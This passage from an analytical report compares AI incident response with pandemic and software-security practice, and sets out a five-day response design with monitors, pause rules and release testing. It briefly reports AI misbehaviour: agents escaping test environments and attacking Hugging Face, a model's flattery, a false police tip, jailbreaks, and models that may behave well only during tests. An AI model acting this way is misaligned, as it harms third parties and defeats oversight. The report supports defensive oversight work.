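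| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | 9 to 10 | unknown | none needed | 4 to start a trial | unknown | Detection, up to the first injection | Doses, protocol, staff |
| Bundibugyo virus, DRC, Oxford vaccine | under 14 to over 90 | unknown | 70 | 129 to start an efficacy trial | not started | Release test | Platform, factory |
| GPT-4o rollback | 3 | overlapped | none needed | almost none | up to 2 | Detection | Earlier version |
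| Espionage with Claude Code | unknown | 10 | unknown | unknown | unknown | Unknown | Power to ban accounts |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | at most 2 | 18, with patch and test | included | included | unknown | Unknown | Existing classifier |
| OpenAI's agents | 32 | 22 | up to 95 | unknown | own copies only | Detection, up to the alert | Security alerts |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | up to 3 | 87 | unknown | unknown | unknown | Characterisation | Transcripts |
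| Haiku 4.5's false police tip | 72 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Detection | Logs |
| Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | may never finish | Distribution | Two-week staged release |

Making the countermeasure was seldom the slowest stage. Moderna spent 65 of 506 days on design and a first batch. Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine reached its first volunteer on day 70, but took another 129 days to enter a trial in the outbreak. The mpox and Sudan virus vaccines already existed, so their delays came from approval, filling vials and delivery.

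The diagnostic tests fit this pattern less well. American laboratories waited as long for a working replacement as they had for the original kit. In South Korea, hospitals started using the kit three days after it was approved, so making and approving it was the longest known stage. In a well-prepared response, design may be the longest stage. Uganda's 2025 trial started so quickly that detection caused the longer delay.

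In the AI cases, most of the known delay came before anyone started on a patch. OpenAI spent three of five days deciding that GPT-4o's flattery needed a rollback, and AISI took 87 days to explain Mythos 5's attack. OpenAI also failed to escalate warnings about its agents, that is, to pass them to someone with the authority to act. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The signs began earlier than the table implies. OpenAI dates the agents' first known attempt to reach the internet through the shared server to 8 May, 18 days before one succeeded.

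The pattern is less certain for lasting repairs. OpenAI described its rebuilt training environment 95 days after it linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents. It may have finished much of the work sooner, but if it didn't, the patch took longer than the 54 days that passed before the alert. No one outside Anthropic can tell how the 18 days of the Fable 5 response were spent. The AI cases therefore give better evidence about what delayed containment than about what delayed patches.

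### The argument from pandemics to AI

People who prepare for pandemics try to do the slow work before an outbreak, and AI developers could try the same. This approach depends on three assumptions, each open to challenge: new threats will resemble old ones, preparation will shorten the response, and planners will know in advance which stage will be slow.

Viruses fall into families whose members share proteins because they share an ancestor, whether or not anyone has classified them. Scientists designed the Covid-19 vaccine in two days partly because they had studied a related virus, MERS. Jailbreaks also fall into types, and Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier blocked most altered versions of attacks already observed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that a failure in one AI model may carry over to others, as software flaws do. But no shared origin of that kind connects flattery,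 a hacking campaign split into innocent-looking tasks, and an invented police tip. Researchers sort such failures into types afterwards, and the next one may not fit any of them. Even viruses in the same family can differ enough to mislead responders, as when the standard Ebola test missed Bundibugyo virus.

The premise is therefore fairly strong for jailbreaks and weak for model failures in general. Control incidents may fall in between, because the circumstances in which they occur are more alike than what the agents do. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and an unintended route to the internet. In all four of Anthropic's cases of unauthorised access, a configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated model to the internet. A developer can prepare for an agent unexpectedly getting online without having to predict what the agent will do there.

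The best evidence that preparation saves time comes from countries that faced similar threats twice. Uganda started a vaccine trial within four days in 2025 after failing to start one in 2022, and South Korea brought in private laboratories about six times faster for Covid-19 than for Zika. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, but the gains are large and it is obvious how preparation would produce them.

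Preparation doesn't last, though. *Responding to Pandemic Risk* (Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues) describes a cycle of "panic and neglect" that has continued since Covid-19. AI defences may go out of date even faster than a stored vaccine, because jailbreaks keep changing. Retraining a detector is presumably much cheaper than replacing a vaccine stockpile, so the second premise holds for preparations that somebody maintains.

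The bottleneck is harder to predict in AI than in vaccine development. The dosing interval and safety follow-up in a trial like Moderna's take about three months for any virus. Detecting dangerous AI behaviour has no fixed minimum time, because it depends on whether anyone is looking for that behaviour. Fixing one stage can also move the bottleneck to another, as happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's improved monitoring caught a breach quickly but the automatic shutdown failed. Planners can learn which stages are usually slow, but they should not put all their effort into one.

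### Differences between a virus and a faulty model

Every dose of a vaccine has to be made, shipped and injected, whereas a provider can copy a patch to all its servers at almost no cost. The pandemic's lessons about factories and filling lines therefore hardly apply to hosted models. Mistakes also spread more easily with hosted models. Inspectors kept the contaminated vaccine from Baltimore away from patients, but the faulty GPT-4o update reached every user within a day. The provider can at least reverse such a mistake quickly.

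Attackers also adapt on purpose, whereas Omicron variants such as BA.5 arose through mutation and selection. Someone who wants to misuse a model can study its new safeguard and keep trying until something works, so a good result in a release test may not hold for long after the patch comes out. Deliberate adaptation matters much less for accidental failures such as the flattery.

Pandemic planners count in days and months, but agents can do serious damage in hours, as they did at Hugging Face. Human criminals are getting faster too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and passing its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Even a patch delivered in two days, which would be extremely fast for a vaccine, comes too late for the first victim of such an attack, so only containment could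 be quick enough.

Access to evidence also differs. Any hospital that treats patients can take samples, although test developers in 2020 struggled to obtain them. Conversations with a hosted model and records of its actions usually stay with the provider. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. The two companies worked out the connection only by comparing what each had found. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that developers, cloud providers and makers of applications each see some of the signals, and nobody sees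 them all.

Finally, the AI developer may have caused the harm. Moderna did not cause Covid-19 and stood to gain from a fast response, but an AI developer that investigates its own model may find evidence that could be used to sue it. The closest pandemic parallel is the CDC, which made the faulty test kit and then assured the FDA that testing met the country's needs. Pandemic planning therefore offers little guidance on how to investigate an organisation that is also responsible for fixing the problem.

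### Public health as a model for AI

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argues in Georgetown Security Studies Review that testing AI models for dangerous abilities is not enough if the government has no plan for what to do when a test finds one. He calls for planning modelled on the White House pandemic office, which Congress established after Covid-19 and which also advises the president directly. The July attack gives his argument some support, since OpenAI had not decided in advance which agent behaviours its staff had to escalate.

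Wasil also concedes that scientists understand pathogens much better than advanced AI, and that AI threats are more varied. Both differences matter a great deal for characterisation, which took a long time in several of the AI cases. Staff can learn whom to call through drills, but they would still have to work out why a model attacked a stranger's software project.

In *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, Lipskiy and Flowerday apply public health planning to the AI systems that hospitals use. They object that oversight concentrates on developing a model, checking it locally and approving it once, and pays little attention to failures that affect many sites after deployment. The pandemic comparison works well here. If a diagnostic model misses one extra tumour a month at each of 200 hospitals, each hospital may overlook its own case, but someone who pools the records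 could notice 200 extra missed tumours a month.

*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It argues that pathogens attack human bodies, which change little and have been studied intensively, while AI systems can do harm through computers, institutions and economies, few of which were built to withstand such an attack. The essay also contrasts the established rules for reporting disease with the absence of any body to receive reports about AI. That contrast is out of date, because California and the EU have both named one. The point about the range of targets still holds, because AI has no equivalent of swabbing everyone with a cough.

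Even this critic accepts that the comparison can be useful for analysis. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that the nuclear comparison, which is also disputed, has a similar benefit because it gets people to discuss more ambitious policies. These benefits are a good reason to look at how other fields work, but they are not evidence that those fields' methods will work for AI.

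### Software flaws as a rival model

Software security may be the more natural comparison. It also deals with deliberate attackers and patches that are easy to copy, and O'Brien and colleagues based their framework for AI incidents on it. Its central practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the details are usually published 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. The wait lets users install the patch before attackers learn the details.

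Many users don't install patches in time. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives Verizon's median of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. But organisations in Verizon's study had fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, so its median presumably covers only the repairs they finished. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start using a flaw, on average, about seven days before its patch comes out.

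In AI, the bottleneck has also moved quickly. Finding software flaws used to be the slow part, but since Project Glasswing gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, people can't verify and fix the flaws fast enough. By 22 May 2026, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported in open-source projects. Most of the reports were recent, and a patch took two weeks on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. According to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8% of all findings had reached a maintainer five months into the project, and 0.8% had a confirmed fix.

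Companies moved much faster on their own code. Users of Anthropic's security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using another Claude model. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Hosted and open-weight models differ in a similar way, because only the provider of a hosted model can both write and install a patch.

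Rushing a fix can cause new failures. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Outages then hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within a week, which suggests that rushed patches were breaking things. The link is uncertain, but the possibility is a good reason not to skip the release test to save time.

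Software security is a weaker guide to repairing a model's behaviour. A programmer can usually find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack no longer works, but a model's tendency to flatter isn't in any one line of code, and retraining the model to remove it may change other behaviour too. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that coordinated disclosure has developed over three decades but lacks precedents for many problems specific to machine learning. Coordination is especially hard when one flaw affects several companies' systems.

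Many AI companies lack even basic procedures for handling reports of flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security.

Software security is the better model for handling reports, deliberate attackers and users who don't install patches. Public health is more useful for detecting harm when data are incomplete and for deciding how much evidence a countermeasure needs before release.

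### Incidents missing from the table

The table contains only incidents that somebody detected and described publicly. Incidents that stay hidden longest are the most likely to be missing, so detection is probably even slower than the AI cases suggest. For example, if an undetected incident has a 2% chance of discovery each day, the average delay is 50 days. Investigators who look back after 90 days will know of about 84% of the incidents, and the average delay among those will be only 33 days.

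Counting incidents has a related problem. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, a count combines three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful incidents per use × share recorded

If use doubles and the share recorded also doubles, the count quadruples even though the system is no more dangerous per use.

California requires companies testing driverless cars to report collisions, which provides a rare chance to check public records against better data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with a database built mainly from news coverage, in which the average incident appeared 170 days late. The paper used each source to judge whether incidents were rare, spreading or under control at a given time. A conference summary of the paper gives the agreement between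 the two sets of judgements as 0.062, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Experts who read the same news-based data picked out changes that the statistics had missed. The paper calls its lowest category "no evidenced occurrence" because a lack of recorded incidents may only mean that nobody was looking for them.

Better automatic monitoring would fill only some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, so these are especially likely to go unrecorded.

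Some quick successes are probably missing too. A developer that blocks a jailbreak within a day of noticing it has little reason to publish a timeline, whereas a serious failure may lead to a long investigation. Leaving out the quick successes would make published responses slower than typical ones, while leaving out the undetected incidents would make them look faster. Only the developers have the records to tell which effect is larger.

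## A design for response within days

Because the bottleneck differs from case to case, a developer that wants to respond within days has to prepare every stage in advance. The example design here allows 120 hours, or five days, from the first dangerous use to having a patched model on all the provider's servers. It adds a triage step, in which staff make a quick first judgement of how serious an alert is and who should deal with it.

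| Stage | Hours | Comparable times in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | 15 minutes for OpenAI's escaped model in September 2026; 3 days for GPT-4o's flattery |
| Triage | 6 | About 5.5 hours from OpenAI's alert of 19 July to the first action |
| Characterisation | 36 | 10 days for the espionage with Claude Code; 87 days for Mythos 5's attack |
| Patch | 24 | At most 18 days for Fable 5, including characterisation and testing |
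| Release test | 24 | Almost none for the GPT-4o rollback |
| Distribution | 18 | About 24 hours for the GPT-4o rollback; 12 hours claimed by Z.ai |
| Total | 120 | |

The hours are illustrative, and no public case that required a new patch has met all of them. The time allowed for characterisation is the most ambitious. These times suit a jailbreak of a hosted model, where the developer can retrain a classifier. Retraining the model itself would probably take longer, and for an open-weight model the last stage may never end.

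Halving the patch stage saves 12 hours and brings the total down to 108. If a hurried patch then fails its release test, the team has to repeat both stages, which can take up to another 48 hours, four times the time saved.

Slow detection adds far more time. If the developer takes seven weeks to notice the behaviour, detection alone lasts 1,176 hours and the total rises to 1,284 hours, or about 53 days. Halving the patch stage would then save less than 1%. A seven-week delay is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet for 54 days before the alert that stopped them.

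Responders have to contain a threat before the patch is ready. In December 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Under the time budget, responders would contain a threat by the end of triage, at hour 18. This is soon enough for most jailbreaks but too late for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where agents gained administrator access in less than 13 hours. Attacks by agents have to be detected within minutes, and software or on-call staff must be able to stop the agents at once.

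### Getting an alert to someone who can act

Several cases from different fields support the need for a route from the people who see a problem to the people who can stop it. Neither the testers' doubts about GPT-4o nor the June alert about OpenAI's agents stopped anything, and the FDA learned from the press how few laboratories could use the CDC's kit. It is obvious how a better route would have helped. There is less evidence that such a route is enough, and OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September 2026 suggests that it isn't.

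O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the work to a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems day and night. A week has 168 hours, so each round-the-clock post needs at least four people, or five to cover holidays.

Even a large team can't read everything. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in test environments because there is so much data. The federal guidance of October 2026 cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. A reasonable compromise is for AI to read everything and for people to check what it flags, plus a random sample of what it passes. Without the sample, people wouldn't see the problems the monitor missed.

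### When to pause

An alert rarely proves that something is wrong, so staff need a rule for acting on suspicion. They should pause when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm that pausing would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of pausing. Put another way, they should pause when p is greater than C ÷ H.

Suppose an agent in an internal test starts scanning the company's network. Pausing the test for a day would cost $50,000 in idle computers and delayed work, but would avoid $2 million of harm if the agent is breaking out. The threshold for pausing is therefore a 2.5% chance of a breakout. Staff who see a 5% chance should pause, because the expected saving is $100,000, even though 19 in 20 such alerts will be false.

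Pausing a public model costs much more, and a milder measure may be better. Suppose staff think a reported jailbreak has a 10% chance of being serious. Pausing the model for a day would cost $20 million and, if the jailbreak is serious, prevent $100 million of harm. The expected benefit is $10 million, so they should leave the model running. Making the classifier stricter for a day would cost $1 million in lost business and prevent $60 million of that harm, for an expected net gain of $5 million. Responders should therefore compare several measures, including partial ones.

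False alarms can make a good rule unworkable. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a week, ten of which are dangerous. It flags nine of the ten, but also one in 1,000 of the harmless runs, or about 1,000, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. At the costs in the first example, pausing for every alert would cost about $50 million a week to avoid $18 million of harm. If triage dismisses 95% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses one real alert, 8 of the remaining 58 are real, or 14%. Pausing for all 58 would cost $2.9 million and avoid $16 million of harm.

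Triage therefore does as much as the monitor to make pausing practical, but harm may continue while staff decide what to do. OpenAI's 30-minute rule handles this by making a pause the default. False alarms also tire the people who answer them, even at 50 a week.

These quantities are hard to estimate well in the middle of the night, so a developer can set a threshold for each kind of alert beforehand. The developer may set this threshold too high, because it pays the whole cost of a pause while outsiders may suffer most of the harm. If the developer in the first example counted only a tenth of the $2 million in harm, its threshold would rise from 2.5% to 25%, and it would ignore many alerts that justify a pause. An independent reviewer who checks the harm estimates could correct some of this bias.

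### Who may stop a model and who may restart it

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a response plan name the people who can order each measure. They would consider automating the response when human intervention would be too slow, such as when somebody is copying a model's parameters out of the company. For other cases they describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it. Amazon's customer service staff can similarly pull a defective product from sale.

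In the federal guidance, as Johnson describes it, the agencies instead want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. That makes sense for restarting, when there is time to brief them. But if a pause also had to wait until an executive had been briefed, the company could lose the hours that matter most. It would be better to let any on-call responder pause a test and require an executive to approve restarting it.

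Vaccine trials add an independent safety board to this arrangement. O'Brien and colleagues describe how this worked in 2020. When a participant in a Covid-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the investigator told the company, which told the FDA and the board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its advice. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson paused trials this way. The process can be cumbersome, since AstraZeneca needed approval from several countries' regulators, but the company, which had money at stake, did not decide alone when to resume.

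AI developers' published policies seldom go this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risk. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. The researchers judged documents rather than practice, so some companies may have clearer internal rules, but rules missing from the official policy may not help staff much in an emergency.

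### Explaining an incident in 36 hours

A team with 36 hours needs to know which situations trigger a model's behaviour, which versions of the model show it, and whether a proposed change stops it. The team can't expect to explain everything about the behaviour in that time, but it can answer these three questions by replaying the incident from saved records.

The AI Security Institute's study of Mythos 5 gives an idea of the computing power required. Its 225 main replays could total 11,250 turns. If each turn takes a minute, one copy of the model would need almost eight days, while a hundred copies running in parallel would finish in about two hours. A team that has to wait for computers to become available could use up its 36 hours before it learns anything.

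Developers can use the reserved machines for low-priority research and interrupt that work when an incident begins. They also have to save the exact model version, its instructions and the results of its actions, because the team can't replay the incident without them.

It is harder to reserve people than machines. O'Brien and colleagues would include AI developers, security staff, lawyers, communications staff and outside experts on the response team. Responders should also have a capable model on their own servers, as Hugging Face advised after its break-in.

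The evidence for this part of the design is mixed. The replays at AISI were informative, and Uganda's preparations show that standing capacity can save weeks in an epidemic. But AISI has not published how many of its 87 days it spent waiting for staff or computers, so it is unclear how much time a reserved team would have saved.

### Patches and their release tests

Safeguards should be easy to update. The evidence for this recommendation is good for jailbreaks, because Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier from one example of each type and Anthropic has retrained a classifier that was already deployed. But the evidence is weak for a model's own failures. For example, no published experiment shows a quick patch for an agent that attacks a stranger's project even after learning that the stranger is real.

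While a team prepares the patch, it can restrict access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe five ways to do this: restricting particular users, the number of requests, particular features or particular uses, or shutting the model down. In one of their scenarios, a company finds that people are running harmful agents on its model and lowers the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

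A rushed patch can do serious harm, which is a reason to keep the release test even when time is short. The US Department of Defense cites a case at a NASA research facility where a security patch stopped the equipment that monitored a large oven, and a fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The update had also restarted the computer and interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

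Developers can save time more safely by agreeing in advance which attacks and ordinary requests the test will include, what counts as a pass, and who signs the result. The best evidence for this is the FDA's agreed process for updating vaccines, under which it authorised new Omicron vaccines in 62 days. AI developers have no comparable record yet.

The number of trials determines how much a clean result can prove. If a patched model fails in a share f of cases, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives roughly

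f = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If testers see no failures in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

This works well for false refusals, because testers can draw ordinary requests at random from real traffic. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean many false refusals on a busy service. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure, which software could probably run within the 24 hours.

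Rare faults are much harder to exclude. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations has about a 97% chance of being missed in a test of 3,000, but would occur about 100 times a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. Testers would need 300,000 clean trials to rule it out, and they would have to know what to look for. More trials would not have helped OpenAI find the flattery in GPT-4o, because no test in its release process measured it.

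The trials also have to be independent. If a language model writes 3,000 variants of ten attacks, testing them may be closer to running ten trials than 3,000. After ten trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

The rule also fails for attackers, because they don't choose their prompts at random. If 0.1% of varied attempts succeed, someone who automates 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. A model that recognises tests may also behave well only during them.

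A release test for a jailbreak patch therefore needs skilled people who try to break the patch and record how long they spend. Developers can also release the patch in stages. If 1% of a service with 10 million daily requests gets the patch for three hours, staff can check about 12,500 real requests for false refusals before everyone else receives it. They would still miss faults that users like, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

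### Customers, copies and contacts

To distribute a patch, the developer needs a list of who runs which version of the model. Warning everybody without one would be hard, as the use of Chinese models at DoorDash and Cursor shows, but nobody has yet demonstrated that a list speeds up a real patch. Hosted providers already have most of this information in their customer records. The list will always be incomplete for open-weight models.

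A list is more useful if customers have agreed beforehand to possible restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that let the developer restrict a model in an emergency, and fallback plans for customers who depend on it. A hospital might switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A developer is more likely to pause a model early if it knows its most vulnerable customers can manage without it.

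Responders also need named contacts at other developers and in government, who may hold part of the evidence, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise, found that established relationships were key to coordination and that participants did not understand the federal arrangements well. People who are unfamiliar with the official procedure will call someone they know, so it makes sense for responders to meet their contacts before an emergency.

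The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a channel for sharing information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. In slides for a NIST workshop, it warned against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability". The Forum's members have an interest in lighter reporting rules, but the warning is sound, because a regulator that receives a report within 24 hours still can't patch the model.

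International contacts are weaker. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries. It found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises.

### Drills

The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, summed up one finding of an expert roundtable in Athens as "Response capacity exists on paper only". Drills are the obvious way to test a plan. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists don't expose operational blind spots.

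A useful drill would be unannounced and timed. An organiser could plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous agent in the logs on a Saturday night, then record when someone notices, who gets called and whether the off switch works. The drill would fall on a weekend because problems can emerge then, as when OpenAI discovered the extent of GPT-4o's flattery. The measured times would replace the guesses in the 120-hour budget. Such a drill might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before September.

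Each drill tests only the situations its organisers thought of, so O'Brien and colleagues would also train staff to handle behaviour that nobody has identified yet, giving them general severity thresholds and temporary measures to use while they investigate. The evidence for drills from AI is still indirect. The strongest support comes from epidemics, where Uganda and Rwanda had practised beforehand and started vaccine trials within days.

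### What published response plans cover

O'Brien and colleagues wrote one of the first detailed plans in 2023, and much of it anticipates the events of 2026. One of their scenarios, for instance, features agents that carry out cyberattacks. But they planned for models that companies had released to customers, while the worst control incidents of 2026 came from tests inside companies and research institutes, where cutting off customers would have achieved nothing.

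Since 2025, researchers have turned to loss of control, and Gruetzemacher (2026) reviews their work in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Two groups at the research institute RAND wrote about organisational readiness and the institutions a response would need, while Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, produced a more specific playbook. Gruetzemacher's own plan is for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control and that people could stop only at extreme cost.

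For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that stop a system automatically and can be reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. If an AI system actively resists control, he wants officials to escalate in steps, from closer monitoring to disconnecting networks and, in the worst case, shutting down the power supply. Companies could install circuit-breakers now, but escalation on that scale would need authority from national governments.

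Gruetzemacher also insists on removing the threat before anyone lifts containment. The events of July 2026 support him, since OpenAI's rebuilt server did not withstand agents whose behaviour was unchanged. However, his plan leaves out detection and verification, which caused most of the known delay in that case, so it would be most useful to people who already know they have an emergency.

The US government is still preparing its own guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, IR 8621, on a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026. The report records their views on current practice and gaps in preparedness but doesn't give responders a plan to follow. NIST proposes to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, which NIST (2025) revised a year before the workshop, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also wants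 to clarify what developers, users and the companies that deploy models should each do.

At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. The split is sensible, since existing security guides cover attacks much better. But this work is moving more slowly than the technology. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, said in his abstract (NIST, 2026) that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their plans. OpenAI's agents reached the internet less than two weeks after the workshop.

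China issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover everything from prevention to recovery (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). On severity, they are further ahead than NIST, NSA and CISA, which have no common score yet. But Zhang and colleagues find China's measures for catastrophic risk underdeveloped, because most of its rules deal with content and ordinary security.

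### Who pays between emergencies

Staffing three posts around the clock takes about 15 people. At an assumed $500,000 each, that is $7.5 million a year, excluding computing. A leading developer could afford this and should pay for it, because it profits from the model and controls the repair. A small company or volunteer project could not afford it, but might share a team with others or keep an outside incident response firm on call, as many companies do for ordinary computer break-ins.

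Other parts of the design, such as independent release testing and national exercises, benefit everyone and suit public funding. Gekker and colleagues argue for public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. They also asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank priorities for AI security. Response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, so the participants seem to have seen them as a cheap improvement rather than a decisive one. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias.

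The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tested Fable 5's safeguards. The proposal is mainly about AI that automates AI research, so incident response would get only part of the money.

Governments can cut funding once an emergency fades, as they did with pandemic research. A levy on large developers might be steadier, because it would not depend on yearly budget decisions. It would also make those who create the risk pay for the shared defences. But an agency funded by a few companies might hesitate to order them to stop.

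### Whether fast patching encourages unsafe releases

Critics of rapid response can object that a developer confident of patching a model within days may release it with less testing. This is a moral hazard, in which protection against a loss makes people less careful to avoid it. The size of this effect determines whether response capacity does more good than harm.

Suppose a developer has ten incidents a year, each of which does $1 million of harm a day until the patch arrives. If the developer shortens its response from 20 days to five, the yearly harm falls from $200 million to $50 million. Carelessness would have to raise the number of incidents to 40 a year to cancel that gain. When harm accumulates daily like this, faster patching is probably worthwhile even if it makes developers somewhat less careful.

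Rapid response helps much less when the harm happens at once. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, a patch five days later can't recall the pathogen. The patch can only prevent repetitions, and even one additional release of an unsafe model could outweigh all the benefits of response capacity.

There is little evidence on how developers behave when they can fix a model quickly after release, and two known cases are inconclusive. OpenAI overruled its testers before releasing the GPT-4o update, which it could easily reverse, but nobody has shown that the ease of reversing it influenced the decision. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than any earlier model, even though it could retrain its classifiers.

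Zhang and colleagues put prevention first, comparing it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The World Internet Conference recommends prompt response and containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and testing before deployment for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. A release rule could make the same distinction. A developer could cite its ability to patch a model as a reason for release, but only for harms that a patch can limit.

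Such a rule would be hard to apply, because people sometimes learn how serious a fault is only after release. But more testing can't replace response capacity. Most companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so their release tests are likely to miss some of the dangers that responders will face.
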